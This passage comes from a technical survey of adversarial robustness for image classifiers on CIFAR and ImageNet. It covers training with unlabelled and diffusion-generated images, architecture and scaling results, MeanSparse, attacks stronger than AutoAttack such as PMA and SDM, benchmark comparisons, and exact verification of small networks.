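Going from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises accuracy under attack by five, while going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two more points and raises accuracy under attack by only one. These rates apply to one loss and one training set, and both can improve. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports that a different family of smooth losses beat TRADES on clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested. The attacks included AutoAttack.

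### Unlabelled photographs

The second term of the TRADES loss uses only an image and the network's own prediction, not a label, so unlabelled photographs can serve as training data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves that in Schmidt and colleagues' artificial task, nearly all of the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled, and the learner needs only as many labels as it would for clean accuracy. This requires more examples by a constant factor (72 in the proved guarantee, which is probably higher than necessary). If only a share *a* of the unlabelled examples is relevant to the task, the number of relevant ones needed grows by a factor of 1/*a*.

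The same paper tests the idea on CIFAR-10 with a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled training images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 similar photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came.
3. Train a new network with TRADES on all 550,000 images.

The resulting network classified 89.7% of clean images correctly and 62.5% under the strongest attack in the paper, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra photographs. AutoAttack later lowered the 62.5% to 59.5%. Without adversarial training in the third step, clean accuracy rose to 96.4% but accuracy under PGD fell to zero, so the photographs alone give no protection.

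Mistakes in the guessed labels seem to matter little. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Training on them without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

### Generated images

From 2021, generated images took the place of extra photographs. They come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), list the AutoAttack scores of the main networks of this period. Together with the earlier scores and those from RobustBench, they give the following history for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (or 0.031):

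| Year | Main change | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | None | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Robust self-training | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Generated images (Sven Gowal's group) | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | A better diffusion model (Zekai Wang's group) | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
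| 2023 | A modified architecture (ShengYun Peng's group) | 50 million | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | More images and longer training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The rows usually differ in several ways at once, but some comparisons come closer to isolating one change. With the same 100 million images, Gowal's group got 63.4% from a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) of 36 million weights and 66.1% from one of 267 million, so making the network seven times larger added 2.7 points. Wang's group got 67.3% from the smaller network with only 20 million images from a newer diffusion model. That is almost four points more than Gowal's group got at the same size, although Wang's group also trained somewhat longer.

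Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data and tested with 40 steps of PGD. With only the 50,000 real images, their network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under attack. With only generated images, it had 94.4% and 73.6%. A mixture with 90% generated images did slightly better under attack, at 73.8%. Their network was a type that needs a great deal of data, so generated images would probably help a WideResNet less.

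This is odd if a shortage of photographs limits robustness. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the method of Wang's group uses no additional real data to train the diffusion model. The generated images therefore carry no information from new photographs. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning method, including one that first trains an image generator and then a classifier, so generated images couldn't break the bound in their artificial task. The gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that the 50,000 photographs already contained enough information for much more than 47% robust accuracy, and that PGD training used them poorly.

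Researchers disagree about why generated images help. Bartoldson and colleagues credit the images' quality, which they measure with FID. This score is lower when the statistics of generated and real images match more closely. Their images scored 1.65, compared with 1.82 for Wang's group. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality is not the main factor, and point to earlier findings that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. In their tests, a network trained with generated images also needed fewer independent directions in its internal features to classify well.

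### Architecture and scale

Changes to the WideResNet architecture have gained little. Peng's group redesigned it and trained it on the same 50 million images for the same 2,000 epochs as Wang's group, and accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.07%, or 38 more test images out of 10,000. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which neither network was trained for, the redesigned network did worse (68.7% against 69.8%).

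Bartoldson and colleagues added 2.6 points with a slightly larger network, 300 million higher-quality generated images and 10,000 epochs of training. Because they changed all of these together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. They chose the combination using scaling laws, which also predict a ceiling for this approach.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024), by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, modifies a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each internal feature, it computes the mean and the standard deviation over the training images. At test time it replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

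output = mean, if |value − mean| ≤ α · standard deviation; otherwise output = value

If a feature has a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and α = 0.2, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. Moving the feature from 2.03 to 2.08 then has no effect on later layers. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but give an attacker many places to add small perturbations.

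With this change, Bartoldson and colleagues' network went from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack and lost less than a tenth of a point of clean accuracy. But the new step is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero, as it is for a defence that rounds pixel values. Some of the gain could therefore be gradient masking, and later testing supports this. A further attack reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, which moved it down to second place on RobustBench. This accuracy is 0.6 points below the lowest known for the unmodified network, so the whole gain on CIFAR-10 has disappeared.

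### Vision transformers

WideResNets held the top CIFAR-10 scores for years, while transformers led on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and, in every layer, computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others. Convolutional networks such as WideResNets are instead built to process neighbouring pixels together, which helps when data is scarce. Wu and colleagues reasoned that generated images would remove the transformer's disadvantage. They trained a transformer with 2 × 2 pixel patches on the 50 million images that Wang's group had published, using TRADES with ten PGD steps.

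| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (Wang's group) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Base transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Base transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| Large transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| Large transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

When both were trained for the same length of time, the base transformer beat a WideResNet three times its size by 0.6 points, so the architecture helps a little. Longer training helped more. The large transformer gained 2.8 points from 8,000 more epochs without early stopping, which suggests that training on 50 million images had mostly eliminated robust overfitting.

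The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered even more. With stochastic gradient descent, which is normally used for WideResNets, the base transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy. The Lion optimiser raised this to 94.4%, but improved a WideResNet's robust accuracy by just 0.1 points. The choice of optimiser may be one reason earlier attempts with transformers failed.

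With this much data, raising β, the TRADES weight on stability, from 3 to 6 no longer improved robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 71.3% to 70.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1%.

The large transformer is not on the RobustBench list, but its 74.97% (74.94% in Wu and colleagues' detailed results) is higher than the lowest known accuracy of every network listed there. The comparison favours the transformer somewhat, because the networks on the list have been open to outside attackers for longer.

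### Using the diffusion model's features

Diffusion models can supply more than training images. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to compute internal features that describe what the picture contains. Huang and colleagues train a classifier to reproduce these features even when its input is under attack:

1. Add a small, fixed amount of noise to the clean training image and run it through a frozen diffusion model.
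2. Take the features from the middle of that model.
3. Run PGD on the image and compute the classifier's own features for the attacked version.
4. Pass these through a small trainable network that maps them to the diffusion model's format.
5. Subtract 1.2 times the cosine between the two sets of features from the adversarial training loss.

The diffusion model plays no part after training, so testing takes no longer than for an ordinary classifier. These are some of the results, with the usual limits of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet:

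| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean, without → with features | AutoAttack, without → with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | None | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, base transformer | 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1 million | 68.3% → 69.9% | 35.7% → 36.3% |
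| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | None | 71.9% → 74.5% | 49.4% → 51.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in every case. On CIFAR-10 the gain in robustness shrank from 2.4 points to well under one point once generated images were used, so the benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. On ImageNet the two gains added up almost completely, perhaps because 4 million images is a small number for 1,000 classes.

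Huang and colleagues tested whether features from any network trained on noisy images would work as well as those from a diffusion model. They trained a network with the same design as the front half of the diffusion model to classify noisy images, and used its features instead. With 1 million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.6% with these features, compared with 63.4% without any such features and 64.1% with the diffusion model's. Learning to generate images therefore seems essential. A simple classifier on top of the diffusion features resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, but still needed adversarial training to compete at 8/255.

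### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the best WideResNet's robust accuracy rose from 34.6% in 2021 to 42.7% in 2023. Wu and colleagues' large transformer reached 44.1%, and MeanSparse reached 44.8%. The transformer is the better network for most purposes because it classifies 82.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.1% for the MeanSparse network.

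A large transformer with MeanSparse has the highest ImageNet score on RobustBench, 62.1%, with 78.8% clean accuracy. ImageNet tests limit perturbations to 4/255, half the CIFAR limit, so the score looks better than it should beside the CIFAR scores. Both MeanSparse scores come from AutoAttack and may be too high in the same way as the one on CIFAR-10.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually give a network's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made that comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The gaps are averages in percentage points:

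| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the same architecture | Gap to the best ordinary network | The same gap for the ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The gap to the same architecture is the best measure of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. It covers only the networks for which Bunzel found a published score for exactly the same design, which is all 30 on ImageNet but only 10 on CIFAR-100. Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches, but the CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is too high because the comparison for the top network uses an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is a similar network's score on CIFAR-10.

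The gap to the best ordinary network partly reflects other differences, such as training data. The ImageNet reference, CoCa, reached 91.0% accuracy after learning from an enormous collection of images and captions outside ImageNet. Most of the robust networks had no comparable extra data. This larger gap still matters to someone choosing a network for practical use, because they would be giving up a network like CoCa for a robust one.

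Robust networks now sacrifice less clean accuracy than they once did. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 87.0% to 91.4% over the same years. With a fixed training set, TRADES gives up clean accuracy for robustness, but better data and larger networks have improved both. Researchers still dispute whether some conflict between the two is unavoidable. Among robust CIFAR-10 networks, MixedNUTS (2024), which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes closest to the best ordinary network, trailing it by 4.3 points in clean accuracy.

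## Attacks stronger than AutoAttack, and how much they add (2019–2026)

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so even the best CIFAR-10 scores may be too high. Since 2019, researchers have looked for adversarial examples that standard attacks miss, mainly by changing the loss that PGD maximises. Their attacks often lower measured accuracy by several percentage points more than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy does, but usually by less than half a point more than the full AutoAttack.

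### Errors that cross-entropy misses

The two altered versions of one image from Liu and colleagues, used earlier to introduce the margin loss, show that an attack can fail at a higher cross-entropy loss and succeed at a lower one. The version with a loss of 1.196 fails because the network gives the true class 30.3% and the runner-up 20.2%. The other version has a loss of only 1.057 but succeeds, because the network gives the true class 34.7% and one wrong class 57.5%. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, while the network's prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

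With K classes, the network must be right when the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, because the true class then has more than half the probability. It must be wrong when the loss is above log K (2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet), because the true class then has probability below 1/K and some other class must have more. Both versions of the image have losses between these two values, where a higher loss does not guarantee an error.

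To measure how often this matters, Liu and colleagues looked for test images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they found 190 such images out of 10,000 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 213 with FAB. PGD's failed adversarial examples had higher cross-entropy than the other attack's successful ones, by an average of 0.105 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.201 for FAB. Across their tests, they reported that such cases made up 1.5% to 3% of images.

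That range probably overstates the harm done by the loss, because any two attacks of similar strength tend to each succeed on some images that the other misses. On a ResNet-34, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 1.57% of images that PGD missed, and PGD succeeded on 1.84% of images that the Carlini–Wagner attack missed.

### Aiming at every wrong class

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues aims at each wrong class t in turn, with the loss z(t) − z(y). A made-up case with a single pixel shows why this can help. Let the change δ lie between −1 and 1, and let two wrong classes trail the true class by these margins:

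class A: −0.3 + 0.2δ

class B: −0.5 − 0.7δ

At the original image class A is closer, so an attack on the ordinary margin loss raises δ to 1, where class A's margin is −0.1, and fails. A run aimed at class B lowers δ to −1, where class B's margin is +0.2, and succeeds. If logits were linear in the image, as they are in this example, one run per class would be certain to find the best change, because each run would reach the maximum for its own class and the largest of these is the overall maximum.

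MultiTargeted adds almost nothing to AutoAttack, which already includes a targeted attack. On the TRADES network MultiTargeted left 53.07% accuracy, and AutoAttack left 53.1%.

Targeting every class is slow because it takes many runs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity timed Auto-PGD on a WideResNet from Zekai Wang's group in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026). One untargeted run per image took 272 seconds with cross-entropy and left 70.28% accuracy, while the DLR loss took 276 seconds and left 68.23%. The targeted attack took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. Targeting every class lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 to 3 points but took about seven times as long, and later work has tried to get the same gain from a single run.

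### Switching the loss partway

One way to strengthen PGD is to use more than one loss in the same run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three losses and found the margin loss the most reliable on average, although cross-entropy beat it on some networks. PGD runs that combined cross-entropy with another loss were always stronger than runs with either loss alone. Adding the margin loss lowered accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and adding the DLR loss lowered it by 1.39.

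Al-Najjar and Jelasity applied the idea to Auto-PGD. Their simplest version initialises the attack with cross-entropy and runs the main loop with the DLR loss. On a network without randomness, the initialisation is a single gradient computation, so cross-entropy apparently determines only the first step. That step is 2ε long, enough to move any pixel value from one end of its range to the other. A refined version then takes a few steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class, and switches to the ordinary DLR loss once the choice of that class stabilises.

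On the WideResNet from Wang's group, the simple version reduced accuracy to 67.67% and the refined version to 67.44%, in the same time as an ordinary untargeted run. With the order reversed, so that the DLR loss came first, accuracy was 69.55%. Across nine networks tested at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the refined version lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points more than Auto-PGD with the DLR loss did.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing the untargeted DLR attack in AutoAttack with their own, but their results give little reason to expect lower accuracy from the swap. When they ran each of the two alongside the targeted attack, the combined accuracies differed by at most 0.08 points on those nine networks, and the newer attack was not always better. Its real advantage is speed, as it comes close to the targeted attack's strength in about a seventh of the time.

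### The probability margin

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, replaced logits with probabilities in the margin loss:

p(max) − p(y)

Here p(max) is the highest probability of any wrong class. Like the logit margin, this loss is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. For the two versions of Liu and colleagues' image it is −0.10 and +0.23, so it ranks them correctly. Its gradient is

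p(y) · ∇(−log p(y)) + p(max) · ∇(log p(max))

The first term lowers the true class and the second raises the strongest other class, with each term weighted by its class's current probability. The ordinary logit margin gives both terms a weight of 1, because z(max) − z(y) equals log p(max) − log p(y).

Carlini and Wagner rejected losses based on probabilities in 2016 because the gradient vanishes when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Adversarially trained networks tend to be much less confident, which is probably why the probability margin works on them. Xie and colleagues' attack fell furthest behind AutoAttack on two classifiers that combine a robust network with an ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary network makes the combination more confident.

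The full attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), takes 100 steps. For the first 25 it only lowers p(y), and for the other 75 it uses the whole margin. In each stage the step size starts at 2ε and falls to zero along a cosine curve. Dividing the 100 steps among several restarts weakened the attack, and so did replacing the sign steps with the Adam optimiser.

On ten of the best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at the time, PMA reduced average accuracy to 67.5%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 68.5% with the DLR loss and 70.4% with cross-entropy. Only a small part of this gain comes from using probabilities instead of logits in the loss. An earlier attack with the same two-stage design but logit margins reduced accuracy to 67.6%, while ordinary PGD with the probability margin reduced it only to 68.3%, so the stages and shrinking steps mattered more.

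### The stages of SDM

Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM, has up to five stages, each starting from the previous stage's result. Stage 1 uses the loss −p(y). An attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same steps with this loss as with cross-entropy, because the two gradients differ only by the positive factor p(y). The same is true of PMA's first 25 steps. All three recent attacks therefore start, in effect, with cross-entropy and then switch to a kind of margin loss.

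In stage n, from 2 to 5, the loss for an image that the network still classifies correctly is

(p(max) − p(y)) / (p(max) − p[n])

where p[n] is the nth-highest probability among all the classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In stage 2, p[2] is p(max) itself, so only the constant remains and the attack follows the plain probability margin. Later stages also push down the third, fourth and fifth classes, which leaves more probability for the strongest rival. For the version of the image that failed to fool the network, the stage-3 loss is (0.2024 − 0.3025)/(0.2024 − 0.0983) = −0.96.

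The sequence repeats in cycles. A run of 500 steps has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage. Each step takes about as long as a PGD step.

SDM needs few steps to do well. On a ResNet-34 with ordinary PGD training, SDM succeeded on 56.9% of CIFAR-10 images with ten steps, while PGD succeeded on 56.6% with 500. With twenty steps, SDM succeeded on 58.3%, compared with 57.3% for Auto-PGD with ten restarts of 50 steps. With 500 steps, SDM reached 58.8%.

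Averaged over four kinds of adversarial training, SDM's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.2 points higher than Auto-PGD's. This comparison favors SDM, because the Auto-PGD runs seem to have used cross-entropy loss. On three of the four networks, Auto-PGD's success rate was 3 to 4 points below that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which SDM beat by only 1.8 points on average. At perturbation limits of 16/255 and above on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than SDM.

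### Gains over the full AutoAttack

Several of these attacks have results on the same WideResNet from Wang's group, which has 92.44% clean accuracy. The figures below are from Xie and colleagues, except for the refined loss switching and the targeted attack, which are from Al-Najjar and Jelasity:

| Attack | Gradient steps per image, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.19% |
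| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 100 | 68.17% |
| PGD with alternating losses (2022) | 100 | 67.46% |
| Auto-PGD with refined loss switching (2026) | 100 | 67.44% |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33% |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus 5,000 Square queries | 67.31% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 900 | 67.29% |
| PMA, then targeted Auto-PGD | 1,000 | 67.20% |
| PMA and 16 other attacks | over 4,000 | 67.20% |

The choice of loss changes the result by almost three points among the cheapest attacks. From the alternating-loss attack downwards, the whole range is 0.26 points, or 26 test images. (The targeted attack is part of AutoAttack, so its slightly lower figure must come from differences between the two teams' runs.)

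Xie and colleagues made the same comparison on 29 leaderboard networks. PMA was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy higher by an average of 0.08 points on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on ImageNet, but it took 3% of the time. PMA followed by targeted Auto-PGD was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, reducing accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.15 points in a quarter of the time.

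Running all 17 attacks gives the best estimate of what AutoAttack misses on leading CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of the ten networks, the combined attacks brought accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. On the tenth, a mixture of a robust and an ordinary classifier, the difference was 0.99 points. Because all 17 attacks follow gradients in similar ways, these results are weak evidence of how well an entirely different kind of attack could do.

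SDM gave a somewhat larger gain, although not on leaderboard networks. Across eight networks that Liu and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by an average of 0.41 points. SDM alone had a success rate 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but used 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet transformer, attacked at 8/255, SDM succeeded on 70.31% of images in 3.1 hours, and AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% in 111.9 hours.

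By comparison, the further attack on the MeanSparse network lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two percentage points. Large overstatements of robustness are more likely to come from unusual components in a network than from any weakness in AutoAttack's losses.

Faster attacks are still useful because researchers often lack the compute to run AutoAttack in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and ran 40 steps instead of 100, and its scores were about 0.5 points above RobustBench's. This shortcut introduced a larger error than the one that 17 attacks corrected on nine of the ten networks. Running PMA instead would probably have taken less compute and given more accurate scores.

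### Comparing a hundred implementations

Designers of new attacks usually compare them with older ones using their own code and their own choice of networks and number of steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original designers, under the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tested all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection on four ImageNet networks.

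Their score, optimality, covers all perturbation limits at once. For each network they plot accuracy against ε and measure the area A under the curve. They also take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image, which gives a best-case curve with a smaller area A*. This best-case curve reaches zero at some limit ε₀. If c is the clean accuracy, then

optimality = (c·ε₀ − A) / (c·ε₀ − A*)

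Suppose c is 0.9 and ε₀ is 20/255, so c·ε₀ is 18 in units of 1/255. If A* is 8 and A is 9 in the same units, the optimality is (18 − 9)/(18 − 8), or 90%. An attack scores 100% if it always finds the smallest known change.

For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and untargeted Auto-PGD 97.5%. The basic iterative method of 2016 came third with 94.6%, ahead of the best version of PGD at 93.2%. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD again scored highest, with 99.2%, and the basic iterative method scored 98.0%. None of the leading attacks used a fixed step size.

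The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 97.5% for ℓ∞ changes, while the version in the ART library scored 77.5%. For ℓ1 changes, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. ART runs five restarts by default and the original runs one, so ART used up its passes before it could search for smaller changes.

The original Auto-PGD code did badly on ImageNet, scoring 39.1% for ℓ∞ changes against 97.0% for the version in AdvLib, another library. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The choice of loss can hardly explain a gap of 58 points, because in Xie and colleagues' tests the two losses gave Auto-PGD results within one point of each other on ten of eleven ImageNet networks. The way the code searches for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds may also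 have contributed, since Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each limit.

The ranking therefore measures default settings under a fixed budget as much as the methods, and is most useful for choosing which code to run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on library attacks without checking them, particularly in regulatory tests. It mentions the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

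### Searching for the smallest change

Minimum-norm attacks, such as FAB, record the smallest successful change for each image, so they give accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several of these attacks into a rival to AutoAttack. They added a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its limit when it succeeds and enlarges it when it fails.

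An automatic procedure decided how much computation each attack should get. It started from nothing and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the average optimality most per pass. Scionis and colleagues let it make these choices on 17 robust networks and tested the results on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. With up to 12,000 passes per image, the comparison with AutoAttack at the usual limits was as follows:

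| Norm | Networks on which the combination at least matched AutoAttack | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher (weaker attack) |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower (stronger attack) |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower (stronger attack) |

For ℓ∞ perturbations, AutoAttack kept a small lead, although it averaged at most about 6,700 passes per image on any of these networks. The combination was at a disadvantage here because the procedure chose its members to do well across all limits rather than at the usual one.

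The ℓ2 gains came mainly from networks trained for a different norm. The largest gain among the 13 was on an ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞, whose accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks in the full set of 30 were trained for ℓ2, and on these the two methods gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. AutoAttack's scores thus seem accurate for networks tested in the norm they were trained for, which is how RobustBench normally uses it, and less accurate for networks tested in other norms.

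Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking networks at a single limit. When they varied the ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in the ranking. They accept that their collection of attacks cannot reliably test defences that mask gradients, because all the attacks in it use gradients.

### A million web images

Xie and colleagues also used a different image set instead of a different attack. They built CC1M by taking a million pictures from a larger set of captioned web images and removing placeholders for missing pictures, images without content such as icons, and statistical outliers.

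CC1M has no class labels, so they measured relative robustness, the share of images on which a network's answer stays the same under attack, whether or not that answer was right. Under PMA, the five best ImageNet networks on RobustBench had relative robustness above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on CC1M.

The attack explains very little of this drop. Running AutoAttack on all of CC1M would have taken months, so Xie and colleagues compared attacks on 10,000 of its images:

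| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 20.7% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Mixture of a robust and an ordinary classifier | 29.5% | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.3% | 16.9% | 16.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, different training | 22.8% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| Swin-B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

Changing from PMA to AutoAttack lowers relative robustness by less than a point, whereas changing the images lowers it by about 40.

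These percentages are not robust accuracies, which can only be measured on labelled images. Many web pictures probably show nothing that belongs to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network still has to choose a class, and its first choice may lead the second by so little that a tiny change reverses their order. Neither answer is then right, so the attack has not caused an error in the usual sense. Xie and colleagues see the drop as a sign of vulnerability in wider use. It does show that a network's answers on ordinary web pictures are much less stable than its ImageNet score would suggest.

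### Proofs from the other side

Only a proven lower bound shows how much further better attacks could reduce a network's score.

A computer can sometimes find the exact robust accuracy of a small ReLU network. If we fix which units are on and which output zero, the network is a linear function of the image, and finding the worst allowed change is a standard linear optimisation problem. But the number of possible on–off patterns doubles with every unit, which makes the exact calculation difficult for larger networks.

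Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake expressed this search in 2017 as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a unit has input v and output r = max(0, v), and that v stays between l and u for all allowed changes, with l negative and u positive. The constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ v − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

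The constraints force r to equal v if a = 1 and to be zero if a = 0. A solver then looks for an allowed change to the image that makes the network predict a wrong class. If it finds one, the changed image is an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exists, the network is robust on that image. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no variable a, so networks with many such units are much easier to verify.

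Tjeng and colleagues used this method to find the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST network at ε = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test digits and proved the network's answers robust on all the others. Also in 2017, Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz and others used a verifier to compute the smallest possible adversarial changes for a small MNIST network. They proved that adversarial training made the smallest change 4.2 times as large on the digits they examined, so weak attacks did not explain its benefit there.

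Inexact verifiers can handle somewhat larger networks. On the small CIFAR-10 network and the MNIST network described earlier, certified accuracy is only 0.4 and 0.6 points below accuracy under attack, which leaves little room for better attacks. But training that makes a network easy to verify may also make its adversarial examples easier for attacks to find, so the gaps may not be as narrow for the networks at the top of the leaderboard. Those networks have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for exact verification.

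## Explanations of why small perturbations still succeed (2018–2026)

On nine of ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, a combination of 17 attacks lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. Gradient attacks therefore seem to find nearly all the errors they can reach, and on the best network those errors still affect about a quarter of the test images. The success of such a simple search is fairly easy to explain, but researchers disagree more about why adversarial training leaves so many errors.

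### Why a few dozen steps are enough

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line within the attacker's limit. Their measure for an image x is

γ = max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

The largest error of the linear prediction is zero if the loss is exactly linear. In the earlier example of catastrophic overfitting, the margin loss was −0.5 + 3t(1 − t). The linear prediction there is wrong by 3t², so the largest error along that line is 3, at t = 1.

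A small γ guarantees that even a one-step attack comes close to the worst case. If the loss were exactly linear, FGSM would raise it by G, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In practice, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss by more than G + γ, and FGSM raises it by at least G − γ (ignoring the clipping of pixel values), so FGSM falls short of the worst case by at most 2γ. PGD should usually come even closer.

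Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained with different numbers of PGD steps, at a limit of 8/255. They then tested the networks with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn:

| PGD steps in training | γ, order of magnitude | Clean | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
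| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

With γ near 0.1, FGSM comes within about 0.2 of the highest possible cross-entropy. That gap is small but can matter, since it would lower a true-class probability of 50% to 41%. With γ near 10, the guarantee is useless. These γ values come from a 50-step search on training images, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

Longer attacks fit this picture. On one network described earlier, raising the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

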